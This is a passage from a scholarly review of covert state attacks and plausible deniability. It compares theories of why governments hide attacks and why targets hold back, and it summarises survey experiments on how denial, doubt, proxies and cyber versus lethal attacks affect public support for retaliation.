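The calculation works less well for the operations O'Rourke calls offensive, which aimed to replace hostile governments, mostly communist ones. The United States failed in its first 18 attempts and did not succeed until 1989. Fifteen of these attempts began in 1949 and 1950, and 13 of those had failed by 1956, yet the United States started three more between 1958 and 1961. If the chance of success is close to zero, even a cost of 10 is too high. Ryan Grauer, one of the reviewers, argues that a government that weighed costs and benefits rationally should have learned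 from this record. Governments that survived an attempt were also more likely to enter military disputes with the United States afterward.

Joshua Rovner suggests that leaders may gamble on operations that are unlikely to succeed because they can deny responsibility for failures. That would explain why leaders keep trying them, but it again makes the attacker's domestic politics part of the explanation, including the wish to hide the use of force from voters. Poznansky objects that low cost does not explain why the United States hid its role, because it could have armed rebels or backed a coup openly for much the same money. De Bruin replies that open American backing could have discredited the local allies on whom such operations depended.

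Reputation can also affect how the target responds. Preble reports O'Rourke's argument that covert intervention makes retaliation less likely because it does not directly challenge an adversary's reputation. Shulsky similarly argues that governments that detect an attack may prefer to say nothing, because complaining and then doing little may advertise their weakness. Their concern is how rivals and third countries see them. Of the rival explanations, this is the hardest to separate from the domestic one, because both predict that a government will find restraint easier while an attack is secret.

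### Surprise, sources and methods

Armies hid their plans long before they had to worry about public opinion. Carson's own example of secrecy for military advantage is China's entry into the Korean War in autumn 1950. Chinese soldiers crossed the border in secret, and their early attacks caught UN commanders badly unprepared. Reiter explains that China could not have stayed hidden for long, because it wanted to drive American forces off the Korean peninsula and an intervention small enough to conceal could not have done that. China therefore used secrecy to gain surprise and then fought a massive war openly, though it called its troops "volunteers".

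A target may also keep quiet to protect its intelligence sources. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal other states' violations of international rules but hold back because the evidence would expose how they obtained it. They suggest that an international organisation can help if it can act on the evidence without circulating it widely. This may be another reason Truman kept silent about the Soviet pilots over Korea, since an announcement based on intercepted radio traffic could have warned Moscow that Americans were listening.

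The need for surprise ends when the attack succeeds, so it cannot explain why governments still deny attacks years later. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2026) offers a way to identify other motives. It points out that even without direct evidence, people can guess who carried out a secret policy by asking who benefited from it. A government can reduce their suspicion with a cover story, an overt action that offers another explanation of how it got what it wanted. Such an action may draw unwelcome attention before the secret policy succeeds, but afterwards it makes the innocent explanation more believable. A government that creates a cover story after a successful attack is probably concerned about more than surprise, although it may be trying to protect a method it hopes to use again.

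The need to protect intelligence sources explains why a government stays silent better than why it holds back. A government that cannot publish its evidence can still retaliate in secret, or retaliate openly without explaining how it knows who was responsible.

### Quiet coercion

An attacker may act in secret because it thinks the target will change its policy more readily if nobody sees it give way. Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, describes coercion through deniable attacks below the threshold of war. The attacker uses them to warn the target to adjust its behaviour discreetly and to imply that worse may follow. The target can then comply without admitting that it has yielded to a threat. Troitskiy's examples include covert cyber operations and sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic, which he attributes to Russia.

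This explanation fits the public caution of some Western officials. Troitskiy writes that they may play down such incidents while privately recognising the pattern. CEPA's *War Without End* similarly concludes that Europe has failed to deter Russia's covert campaign more because its response does not match the way Russia fights than because it is unaware of the campaign.

Quiet coercion can fail, however, because a target cannot comply with a demand it has not understood. RAND's *Deterring Russia Beneath the Waves* (2026) counts roughly 44 incidents of cable damage between January 2024 and July 2025 and notes that not all were deliberate. A government therefore has to decide whether a ship's crew dragged an anchor by mistake before it can ask what a foreign government wants. *Hybrid coercion and maritime deterrence in the Baltic Sea* treats this ambiguity as part of the method, because governments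 end up disputing whether an episode was an accident, lawful enforcement or aggression. The ambiguity may protect the attacker, but it also makes the attacker's demand harder to understand.

The governments around the Baltic have also responded publicly. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Sabre-Rattling in the Baltic Sea* (2025), nine disruptions of undersea infrastructure within a year led to a series of public measures. In January 2025 NATO launched Baltic Sentry, and the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of northern European countries, launched Nordic Warden, both to protect infrastructure. These measures were neither discreet compliance nor armed retaliation, so the episode gives little support to the idea that hidden attacks allow their targets to yield. Troitskiy himself warns that relying too heavily on ambiguity could make such attacks seem normal and encourage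 more of them.

Quiet coercion overlaps with the domestic explanation because a target is humiliated only if others see it give way. If the audience that matters is the target's own public, secrecy reduces the domestic backlash against giving way, just as it does for doing nothing. But the domestic explanation requires only that the target not retaliate, while quiet coercion succeeds only if the target also changes its policy as the attacker wanted.

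### Predictions that separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts the target will do after a covert attack. The predictions assume that a journalist reveals the attack, the attacker keeps denying it, and the target's leaders learn nothing new from the report. If the attacker boasted of the attack instead, it would also send a different signal to the target's leaders, and nobody could tell whether the target was responding to that signal or to the public exposure.

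| Explanation | Public learns, leaders' knowledge unchanged | Target can censor the news | Target's leaders already want war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic pressure | Retaliation becomes more likely | Attacker's secrecy matters less, because the target's leaders can hide the attack themselves | Secrecy does not restrain them, and they publicise the attack to win support |
| Signal of limited aims | No change | No change | They disregard the signal and retaliate |
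| Law and hypocrisy | Attacker faces more criticism abroad, but the target is no more likely to retaliate | No change, because the critics who matter are abroad | They retaliate and publicise the breach to justify themselves abroad |
| Lower costs to the attacker | Attacker's reputation may suffer, but the target's response still depends on the damage | No change | They retaliate |
| Target's fear of looking weak abroad | Retaliation becomes more likely if foreign governments learn of the attack too | Retaliation still becomes more likely if foreign governments learn of the attack | They retaliate |
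| Surprise, sources and methods | No change, unless the report exposes a source that the target was protecting | No change | They keep quiet until they are ready to strike |
| Quiet coercion | Compliance becomes less likely | Compliance is possible even after an open attack | They do not comply |

The most useful test is whether leaders retaliate more once citizens learn of an attack that the leaders already knew about. The domestic explanation predicts that they will, while the signalling, legal and cost explanations predict no change. The results are hard to interpret because news that reaches voters usually reaches allies and rivals too, and leaders may then retaliate to avoid looking weak abroad.

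Censorship helps to separate leaders' concern about foreign audiences from pressure by their own public. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign newspaper's exposure of an attack raises the chance of retaliation from 10 to 40 per cent in countries with a free press, but from 10 to 30 per cent in countries that keep the report from their citizens. Leaders in the censoring countries responded only to a foreign audience, so that audience accounts for 20 points of the increase. Only the other 10 points in the free-press countries could then come from public pressure. This calculation assumes that the two groups of countries are otherwise alike, which real ones are not.

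Cases in which leaders already want war do less to distinguish the explanations, because every explanation predicts retaliation. Leaders who need their citizens' support should first publicise the attack, whereas those who want surprise should say nothing until they strike. But a leader might do both in turn, and publicity aimed at voters looks much like publicity aimed at foreign governments. Schuessler argues that the secret wars Carson studied were ones the major powers could tolerate losing. He thinks the stakes would be much higher in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, so he does not expect either side to fight in secret to keep it limited.

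Documents can sometimes show which audience officials had in mind. Preble quotes John Davies of the State Department, who expected Soviet leaders to be reluctant to match the American intervention in Korea because they knew they were "playing with the volatile fire of American democracy". Davies thus believed that fear of the American public would restrain Moscow. The signalling, legal and cost explanations do not require officials to believe this.

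Iran secretly supplied weapons to Shiite militias during the American occupation of Iraq. Preble, citing Carson's research, writes that the Bush administration at first concealed this and then publicised it in 2007. American leaders already knew, so the disclosure comes close to a test in which only the public learns something new. Preble finds no surge of support for escalation, even though Iran shared responsibility for the deaths of at least hundreds of American military personnel. This counts against the idea that publics reliably demand revenge once they learn of an attack. It is weaker evidence against a narrower version of the domestic explanation, in which publicity matters only when voters would punish inaction severely, because many Americans in 2007 were tired of the war in Iraq and had little desire for another.

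## Whether denial and doubt reduce public demand for retaliation

The domestic explanation assumes that people demand less retaliation when they are unsure who attacked them or when the attacker denies it. Survey experiments on Americans suggest that a denial reduces support for force when the evidence leaves room for doubt. The effect is much smaller when the evidence is overwhelming, and an experiment with Russia as the suspect found no significant effect on support for force.

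### Three experiments on sunken tankers

Bloch and McManus ran three versions of their tanker experiment on representative samples of Americans. In the first, in September 2022, 954 people read that ships had sunk two American tankers in the Persian Gulf and that independent observers thought the ships looked like Iranian naval vessels. Some then read that Iran's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and others read that the minister had denied any involvement. Participants rated four possible American responses: public condemnation, economic sanctions, air strikes, and war with an invasion. The researchers combined the ratings into an escalation score from 0 to 100.

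Iran's denial lowered the average score by nearly 14 points on the scale, which does not mean that 14 per cent of people changed their minds. It reduced the average rating by 22 per cent for air strikes and 19 per cent for war, proportionally more than for condemnation or sanctions. This supports the domestic explanation, which is mainly about force.

The researchers chose Iran as a hard test because Americans distrust it. In a second experiment, also in September 2022, 477 people read the same report with Qatar, a friendlier country, as the suspect. Qatar's denial lowered the score by about 20 points and significantly reduced support for each of the four responses, including air strikes and war.

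The third experiment, in July 2023, again concerned Iran but gave its 492 participants much stronger evidence. Sailors on several ships had identified the attackers as Iranian, the US government had released satellite images, and foreign intelligence and news investigations indicated that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack. The denial now lowered the score by less than 3 points, which narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. Of the four responses, only condemnation and sanctions lost a significant amount of support.

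Bloch and McManus conclude that even a thin veneer of secrecy lowers the risk of escalation, but their third experiment suggests a narrower conclusion. In the first two, the evidence was observers' descriptions of the ships, and a sensible reader could have wondered whether another country had disguised its vessels. Bloch and McManus acknowledge that the lack of detail about the observers may have left room for doubt. The large effects therefore come from denials that could have been true. In the third scenario, which is the closest to a denied but obvious action such as Russia's use of soldiers without insignia in Ukraine, the denial made little difference to support for force.

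### Doubt, reputation and insult

A denial might calm people in three ways, the simplest of which is by creating doubt. Some people believe the denial, or at least become less sure of the evidence, and do not want to punish the wrong country. Bloch and McManus expect this reaction from people who distrust their government and news media, and from people who would rather not believe the evidence, such as doves.

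The second concerns the country's reputation. Bloch and McManus compare a government to a professor who has banned reading outside material in class. A student who reads on a phone does little harm to the professor's authority, because the professor may not have noticed, but one who holds up a newspaper forces the professor to react. Similarly, when an attacker denies everything, the government can pretend not to know, and citizens may accept the pretence as enough to protect the country's standing. They may also see an open claim of responsibility as a dare, and a denial as a sign that the attacker did not intend one.

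The third is insult. People feel humiliated when they think someone has deliberately lowered their status, and humiliation makes revenge more attractive. An attacker that bothers to deny its actions may seem less contemptuous than one that boasts about them.

To compare the three, the researchers asked participants how sure they were who the culprit was, how much American credibility and deterrence would suffer if the United States did nothing, and how insulted they felt. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how many points of the change in the escalation score each answer accounted for.

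| | Iran, thin evidence | Qatar, thin evidence | Iran, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 954 | 477 | 492 |
| Total change in score | about −14 | about −20 | about −3, not significant |
| Through doubt | −4.4 (32%) | −12.1 (60%) | −5.3 |
| Through reputation | −3.0 (22%) | −4.7 (23%) | −1.7 |
| Through insult | −1.4 (10%) | −2.0 (10%) | −0.8, not significant |

Doubt is the largest of the three routes in every experiment, and it accounts for most of the difference between Iran and Qatar. A denial from a friendlier country is presumably easier to believe. The percentages cannot be added up to give a full explanation, because the researchers estimated each route in a separate model and the routes can overlap. For example, someone who doubts that Iran was responsible also has less reason to feel insulted by Iran.

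In the third experiment, the denial still made people less certain of Iran's guilt, and the estimated reduction through doubt was about as large as in the first. The rest of the effect disappeared. Apart from doubt, the denial had lowered the score by 9.6 points in the first experiment, but in the third it raised the score by 2.9 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The stronger evidence indicated that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack, so readers may have stopped believing that Iran had meant no challenge. Some may also have found such a brazen lie offensive. Bloch and McManus had considered that reaction in advance and thought it unlikely, because people who see through a denial would understand that it serves another purpose.

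These estimates deserve some caution because participants stated their preferred response before answering the questions about certainty, reputation and insult. Someone who had just opposed air strikes might have expressed more doubt about Iran's guilt to justify that answer, which would make doubt look more important than it was.

The explanation based on distrust also has less support than the one based on doubt. If people believe denials because they distrust official evidence, denials should most influence those who trust the government and the news least. Bloch and McManus found no such pattern. The effect of the denial varied significantly with trust in government in only one of the three experiments, and it never varied significantly with trust in the news. Their warning that falling trust will make the United States more vulnerable to denied attacks is plausible, but it goes beyond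 these results.

### The explosion in Poland

An earlier experiment found no drop in support for force when the suspected attacker denied responsibility. For *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, Pischedda and Cheon surveyed 854 US residents in May 2022, a few months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In their scenario, a major explosion hits a NATO base in Poland used to send weapons to Ukraine, after President Putin warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the deliveries continued. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts name Russia as the likely culprit but cannot rule out an accident. Participants then read that Russia either claimed or denied responsibility.

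The researchers asked about two forceful responses, an American air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine and war against Russian forces there. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups on either.

The result is puzzling because the possibility of an accident should have helped Russia's denial by letting readers believe it without imagining disguised ships or another attacker. The choice of questions does not fully explain why the result differs from those of the tanker experiments. Pischedda and Cheon asked only about force, whereas Bloch and McManus also asked about condemnation and sanctions, but in the first tanker experiment the denial reduced support for force too.

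The most likely explanation is Russia's strength. Bloch and McManus deliberately chose Iran and Qatar, which are much weaker than the United States, so that opinions about escalation would vary. Many Americans may oppose a war with a nuclear power whether or not it admits an attack, so a denial can do little to reduce support for one. Bloch and McManus expect denial to have less effect as the military balance becomes less favourable to the target. If they are right, denial does least to calm the public in the confrontations where escalation would be most dangerous, though fear of the adversary may restrain people anyway.

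Putin's warning before the explosion may also have mattered. It linked the explosion to a public Russian demand, so readers could see a possible motive, and Russia could not withdraw the challenge by later denying responsibility. The Iranian and Qatari governments made no threats in the tanker scenario.

Another possibility is that an open claim by a powerful attacker both angers and frightens people. Pischedda and Cheon found that participants were more willing to stop the weapons deliveries, as Russia wanted, when Russia claimed responsibility for the explosion than when it denied it. If the claim made some people more willing to retaliate and others more willing to give in, average support for force might hardly change. The experiment did not measure the two reactions separately, so this remains a guess.

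The finding about weapons deliveries also bears on quiet coercion, the idea that a state gives in more readily to an attacker that hides its role. In this experiment, the denial made giving in less popular. Pischedda and Cheon suggest that people may see a denied attack as involving little sacrifice, and therefore as a sign of weak resolve. They also suggest that people may not trust an attacker to stop actions it lies about. But the participants knew about both the explosion and the demand, so the study doesn't show how a government would respond to pressure that its citizens never saw.

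Finally, a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the effect is zero. If the two groups were equal in size and about half of each supported an air strike, the difference between them would have a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points. Pischedda and Cheon could easily have missed a small effect, such as the one in the tanker experiment when the evidence was strong. A large effect on support for force is much harder to reconcile with their result. Giving readers the tanker scenario with Russia as the attacker would show whether the suspect's identity explains the difference between the two studies.

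### How sure people want to be

Doubt can reduce support for retaliation even if the attacker says nothing. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, separated doubt from denial by varying how certain the government was about the culprit. According to Bloch and McManus, participants saw only a terse official statement, with no supporting evidence and no response from the accused government. The experiment also varied how long attribution took, how much damage the attack did, and whether it was cyber or physical.

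Certainty and timing affected support for retaliation more than any other factor the study varied. People were less willing to retaliate when the government was unsure of the culprit and when discovery took a long time, and this held for physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. An attacker may therefore benefit even if the secret lasts only a few months. If the bombed laboratory's government first blamed an electrical fault and named the rival half a year later, the public might demand less retaliation than it would have in the first week.

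The amount of damage had no detectable effect on support for retaliation, which was high whatever the scale of the attack. In the historical record, covert attacks tend to be smaller than open ones, so a mild response may reflect their size rather than their secrecy. The researchers varied size and secrecy independently, which helps separate the two effects, and found that secrecy still reduced support. But because overall support was high, doubt can substantially lower demand for retaliation and still leave a leader facing many people who want it.

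Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, tried to find the level of certainty at which Americans begin to support a response. They showed 2,025 people pairs of scenarios that differed in several details and asked which course of action they preferred. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies are 70 per cent certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40 per cent certain that the United Kingdom was responsible in the other. The scenarios also varied the means of retaliation and the chance of escalation. The researchers could then estimate how much each detail affected people's choices.

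The estimated threshold for public support for retaliation was about 60 per cent certainty that the suspect was responsible, but it depended on which country was suspected. At 50 per cent certainty, people were more inclined to support retaliation against China than against Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

A simple calculation shows why a threshold might vary in this way. Suppose a citizen sees a benefit B in punishing a guilty country and a harm C in punishing an innocent one, and let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty. The citizen should support retaliation if

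pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(B + C)

A threshold of 60 per cent means that C is one and a half times B, because 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 0.6. Wrongly punishing an ally would do more harm, so C would be larger. If C is three times B, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. If the citizen already dislikes the suspect and sets C equal to B, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

These values are invented, apart from the 60 per cent, but they show when doubt can change an opinion. If a denial lowers p from 0.7 to 0.55, a citizen with a threshold of 60 per cent stops supporting retaliation. A citizen with a threshold of 50 per cent still supports it, and one with a threshold of 75 per cent opposed it from the start. A small loss of certainty can therefore have a large effect on support for retaliation against one suspect and no effect for another.

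Real people probably do not calculate like this. Jardine and colleagues argue that people deal with ambiguity by relying on what they already think of the suspected country. Doubt therefore protects a state less reliably when the target's public regards it as an enemy. This may also help explain why Qatar's denial worked better than Iran's, and why Russia's made no detectable difference.

### Attacks through proxies

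A government can also create doubt about its role by having a proxy carry out the attack. The public may know which militia or group of hackers was responsible but not whether a foreign government gave the order. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* (Williamson 2024) tested this in three surveys of Americans, using hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. When a proxy carried out the attack, participants blamed the foreign government modestly less and were less inclined to demand sanctions on its senior leaders. The use of a proxy did not change their attitudes to more forceful responses.

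This resembles the tanker experiment with strong evidence, in which Iran's denial significantly reduced support for condemnation and sanctions but not for air strikes or war. In both cases, a hostile state's attempt to distance itself from an attack reduced support for mild responses but left support for force roughly unchanged. This pattern fits poorly with the domestic explanation, because people can blame a government less without becoming more reluctant to use force. Evidence that secrecy reduces blame is therefore not enough to show that it reduces pressure on leaders to retaliate.

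### Anger and the search for a culprit

Anger can push people towards certainty even when the evidence is incomplete. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) began *Can you have it both ways?* by asking why the target of an unclaimed attack often seems sure who is responsible, while other countries with similar information remain doubtful. In 2019, for example, the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman, but Japan and Germany said the evidence was insufficient. Washington had tried hard to persuade these close allies, so they are less likely to have simply lacked the intelligence.

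The researchers' explanation is that angry people feel more certain, want somebody to blame and are less attentive to evidence that points to someone else. Citizens of the target are angrier than outsiders, so they settle on a plausible suspect sooner. Fear should have a different effect, since frightened people tend to feel unsure and examine information more carefully.

To test this, they recruited 402 American adults and divided them into four groups of about 100. Everyone read about a terrorist attack that had caused hundreds of casualties, with a photograph of a ruined building. In the story, intelligence agencies and news reports pointed to the "Sons of Freedom", an invented group that wanted foreign troops out of its homeland. The researchers varied whether the attack hit "your country" or "a foreign country", and whether the group had claimed it.

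When nobody claimed the attack, 51 per cent of those who read that their own country had been hit blamed the Sons of Freedom with at least some confidence, compared with 34 per cent of those who read about a foreign country. When the group claimed the attack, there was no significant difference. The researchers had predicted this, because anger has little influence on whom people blame when a group has claimed responsibility.

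Anger was the main feeling for 33 per cent of people whose own country had been hit, compared with 20 per cent of the others. In a mediation analysis, anger accounted for about 4 points of the 17-point gap in confident blame. Fear was also more common among people whose country had been hit, but it explained none of the gap.

The study is small, with about 100 people in each group. The 17-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so the true difference could be slight or very large. Participants also named the culprit before they described their feelings. The researchers chose this order because naming an emotion tends to weaken its effect on judgement, but it means some participants may have become angry because they had already decided whom to blame.

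The results nevertheless expose a weakness in the claim that doubt protects an attacker. After an unclaimed attack, the target's own citizens may decide who was responsible while foreign governments remain undecided, and domestic pressure comes from those citizens. But anger did not remove all doubt. Even when their own country was the target and both intelligence agencies and the media had named a suspect, about half the participants did not confidently blame that suspect.

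A real attack would produce far stronger emotions than a fictional report in an online survey. Pischedda and colleagues note that researchers cannot ethically provoke anger that intense, and they expect real anger to have a larger effect on whom people blame. If they are right, survey experiments exaggerate how well doubt and denial protect an attacker. These experiments also record opinions within minutes, whereas newspapers and politicians might repeat an accusation for weeks after a real attack. However, Pischedda and colleagues did not ask participants what they wanted their government to do, so the study does not show that confident blame leads to demands for retaliation.

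Uncertainty about who was to blame has preceded both public calls for war and government restraint. Pischedda and Cheon cite the sinking of the American warship *Maine* in Cuba in 1898. "Remember the Maine" became a popular rallying cry for war with Spain, although nobody had established that Spain was responsible. After suicide bombers attacked the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in 2000, Pischedda and colleagues note, the US government suspected al-Qaeda, but Presidents Clinton and Bush both declined to retaliate because they lacked conclusive evidence. The presidents' own doubts may have held them back, regardless of what the public believed.

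### From survey answers to pressure on leaders

The experiments cover only attacks that the public hears about. A poll about a real attack gives some indication of what happens when only part of the public is aware of one. In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had been stealing information from American companies and government agencies through software made by SolarWinds. US officials blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a poll of 2,500 Americans taken soon afterwards. In the poll, 42 per cent preferred to respond with a cyber or physical attack, and just over 57 per cent preferred sanctions, a public denunciation or no response.

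Fewer than half of those polled had seen at least some news about the hack. Of this group, 39 per cent wanted a retaliatory cyberattack, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. The difference fits the idea that attention creates pressure, although people who follow the news may differ in other ways too. The poll provides less evidence about the effect of denial. It had no comparison group that read a Russian admission, and Americans may have been reluctant to retaliate because the hackers had stolen information without destroying anything.

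All of these surveys sampled people in the United States, a country that can attack most others without much fear of defeat. Citizens of a weaker state might oppose retaliation whoever was responsible, so a denial would change little. Bloch and McManus are optimistic that their results apply elsewhere, because the effect of a denial did not depend consistently on how hawkish, nationalistic or trusting a person was. Countries with a different mix of these traits should therefore react in much the same way.

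Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They ran 15 tests, checking in each of the three experiments whether five traits changed the effect of the denial on the escalation score. Three were significant at the 95 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about one. The significant traits differed between the first and third experiments, so there was no clear pattern, but samples of around 500 people are too small to rule one out. An experiment in a country such as Ukraine or Iran, which have both suffered denied attacks, would be more informative.

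It is also uncertain how far leaders act on such opinions. Bloch and McManus cite surveys in which public opinion influenced the preferences of politicians in democracies, but they also expect politicians and officials to care about reputation and insult at least as much as ordinary citizens do. If so, a denial could persuade leaders to hold back even if the public played no part. Evidence that denial calms people is therefore compatible with the domestic explanation but does not establish it. In Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment on military cadets, by contrast, deniable attacks made an escalatory response more likely, though a milder one.

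Records of what governments did in real crises offer less support for deniability than the first tanker experiments do. In *Escalation Management in Gray Zone Crises*, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2022) used data on 364 international crises between 1963 and 2015 to examine whether states respond less violently when an adversary starts a crisis through a proxy. According to Sukin and Hedgecock's summary, crises that began with a proxy were more likely to escalate, even when the proxy's first move was nonviolent. Governments may have wanted to punish the sponsor to discourage it from using proxies again. But states do not decide at random when to use proxies. If they use them mostly against bitter rivals, the rivalry could explain the escalation, and the same crises might have become even more violent if the sponsors had attacked openly.

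## Whether the public reacts less to cyberattacks than to lethal attacks

In many of these surveys, the imaginary attackers sank ships or blew up buildings. People may want less revenge for a cyberattack than for attacks like these, even when they know who carried it out. If so, some of the restraint that looks like an effect of secrecy is due to this weaker desire for revenge, and exposing the attacker would do little to end it.

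Hedgecock and Sukin describe two main theories. In a "means-based" theory, the type of attack determines the response, so a cyberattack is less likely to bring retaliation than a kinetic attack, which uses physical force. In an "effects-based" theory, the material consequences of the attack determine the response. Deaths need to be considered separately from other consequences, because people may care far more about them than about money or machinery.

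Suppose the rival government in the laboratory example had wrecked the equipment with malicious software instead of a bomb, and everyone knew it. If the means of attack matters, citizens would be calmer than after a bombing that did the same damage. If only the damage matters, they would be equally angry after either attack. If deaths matter most, they would stay fairly calm after either attack unless they learned that a technician had died.

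### The same damage by different means

According to Hedgecock and Sukin's summary, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found that the public was less likely to support retaliation after a cyberattack than after a kinetic attack with the same effects. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) describe one proposed explanation, which is that people naturally want vengeance but associate the virtual world with less danger, so the two reactions conflict. Scholars call the gap between cyber and conventional conflict a "firebreak" because it may keep a cyber conflict from becoming a conventional one.

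Fear may also explain the gap in support for retaliation. The Washington Post reported on a survey of about 1,000 people, many of whom would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike. They often feared that the United States would suffer more in a long exchange because it depends on the internet more than its adversaries do. People who reason this way may be just as angry about a cyberattack as about a bomb. In the model of the leader's decision, their fear concerns c, the expected harm from escalation, so they might still resent a leader who did nothing.

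Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment on 735 cadets at the US Military Academy also held the harm constant. Every cadet read that an attacker had crossed the Somali border and struck American forces in a coastal city. The casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The researchers varied the type of attack (cyber or armed) and the attacker (the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor). Each cadet then chose one response from a list that included armed force, a cyber operation, sanctions and no response.

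Their finding that deniable attacks make escalation more likely seems to contradict Kreps and Schneider, but their definition of escalation may explain much of the conflict. They count an armed reply to a cyberattack as escalation, but an armed reply to an armed attack as proportional if it hits whoever carried out the attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 per cent of cadets choose an armed strike on Iran after a cyberattack by the Iranian army, and 70 per cent after an armed attack by the same army. The escalation rate is then 50 per cent for the cyberattack and zero for the armed attack, even though fewer cadets want armed force after the cyberattack. The finding is therefore compatible with a public that is less eager to use force after a cyberattack.

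The cadets also tend to be more hawkish than civilians, as Sukin and Hedgecock note. The scenario in the experiment is unusual too, since few people have heard of a cyberattack that caused a dozen casualties in a single city. Any experiment that equalises the harm has this difficulty, because a bomb can easily kill people and a cyberattack rarely does. Respondents may assume that the deaths from a cyberattack were accidental, and so react to the attacker's apparent intention as well as to the weapon.

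### How much deaths matter

Other experiments suggest that the weapon matters much less once people have died. Sarah Kreps and Debak Das (2017) found that the consequences of a cyberattack, especially deaths, strongly affected support for retaliatory air strikes. According to Shandler and colleagues, Kreps and Das also found that agreement between the two main American parties about who was responsible could offset some of the loss of support when attribution is doubtful.

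In October 2018, Shandler and colleagues ran an experiment that varied both whether an attack killed people and whether it was a cyberattack or conventional terrorism. It had 1,848 participants, of whom 607 were in the United States, 597 in Britain and 644 in Israel. Four groups watched different versions of a professionally made television news report about an attack on the railways, and a fifth group saw no report. In the lethal versions, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the non-lethal versions, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Nobody had yet identified the attackers in the cyber versions.

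Participants then rated their support for cyber strikes and missile strikes against military and civilian targets, on a scale from 1 to 6. Support was as high after the lethal cyberattack as after the lethal conventional attack. It was about 0.4 points lower after the non-lethal cyberattack, the largest drop in any group. The researchers call this a lethality threshold, meaning that a cyberattack has to kill before people respond to it as they do to conventional terrorism.

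A drop of 0.4 points is 8 per cent of the scale's range. Each step to the right on a seven-point scale of political views raised support for retaliation by 0.2 to 0.3 points, so replacing a deadly bombing with an online theft made about as much difference as moving one or two steps to the left. This is a real effect, but many people who wanted retaliation for the bombing would still want it for the theft.

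The American participants did not show the pattern, as their support for retaliation hardly varied between the groups. The British and Israeli participants accounted for most of the overall result. The researchers suggest that Israelis, who live with continuing conflicts, may find it easier to imagine whom to strike, and that the desire for revenge differs between countries. Each group had only about 120 Americans, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The American result still matters because most research on this subject uses American samples.

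The experiment also cannot show that deaths alone made the difference. A derailment wrecks a train as well as killing passengers, whereas a theft of credit card money destroys nothing and looks like ordinary crime, as the researchers acknowledge. Malicious software that ruins expensive machines without hurting anybody falls between the two. For example, the Stuxnet worm broke Iranian centrifuges by making them spin too fast.

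Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, suggest that enough economic damage can raise support for harsher retaliation, as deaths do. Like Jardine and colleagues, they varied several details of each scenario at once. Americans generally preferred to answer a cyberattack in kind, but they supported harsher responses as deaths and economic damage increased. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports that respondents treated billions of dollars in damage much like several deaths, and that no clear threshold separated severe attacks from less severe ones.

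This is hard to reconcile with a strict lethality threshold, but the size of the financial losses may explain the difference. The railway attackers stole tens of millions of dollars, perhaps a hundredth of the largest losses in Leal and Musgrave's scenarios. People may therefore respond to total harm, giving deaths heavy weight, and a non-lethal attack may seem minor because most non-lethal attacks are. However, the scale of an attack had no detectable effect in Hedgecock and Sukin's experiment, which does not fit this account.

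Leal and Musgrave's respondents were also more willing to retaliate against a state or a terrorist organisation than against individuals acting alone, perhaps because they thought punishment would deter an organised attacker. A government that carries out an attack may therefore be better protected from retaliation if it persuades people that unaffiliated hackers were responsible than if it blames a militia it is known to support.

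Election interference is a harder case for a theory based on total harm, because it can do serious political damage without killing anybody or destroying property. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks have run experiments on how Americans react to it, and Hedgecock and Sukin report that this research found a preference for restraint. Citizens may consider interference a grave wrong and still think a bombing raid would be an absurd response. The type of harm seems to limit which responses people consider fitting.

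Cyberattacks make people angry. In Shandler and colleagues' mediation analysis, anger raised support for retaliation by about 0.10 points after a cyberattack and 0.11 after a conventional one, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not explain the demand for retaliation. Both estimates compare people who watched a report with a control group that saw none. But the control group already supported retaliation as strongly as people who had watched a report of a deadly bombing, which leaves little overall increase for anger to explain.

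The researchers had not expected this result. They ran a follow-up experiment with 737 people and found that participants who had seen no report were imagining an attack with many casualties. If officials announce that a foreign power has attacked the country but refuse to give details, citizens may therefore picture something much worse than a theft of data. A full, plain account of the damage might calm them more than withholding the details would.

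### A cyberattack as a reply

Cyberattacks may help leaders hold back in another way. In *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, Shandler (2026) argues that a cyberattack, even a minor one with little practical effect, can satisfy voters who expect military force. In a survey experiment, participants evaluated a president who had used either cyber or conventional force, and they regarded even brief, inconsequential cyberattacks as forceful enough to fulfil a president's threat. A leader could therefore get out of a crisis without using conventional force or appearing to voters to back down.

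The experiment concerns audience costs, the public disapproval leaders face for breaking a promise, whereas the claim about secrecy depends on public disapproval of inaction. If voters accept a cyber reply as keeping an explicit promise of force, voters who heard no promise would plausibly accept one too. But voters who have just watched a report of seven deaths may want a stronger response than one that only keeps the president's promise.

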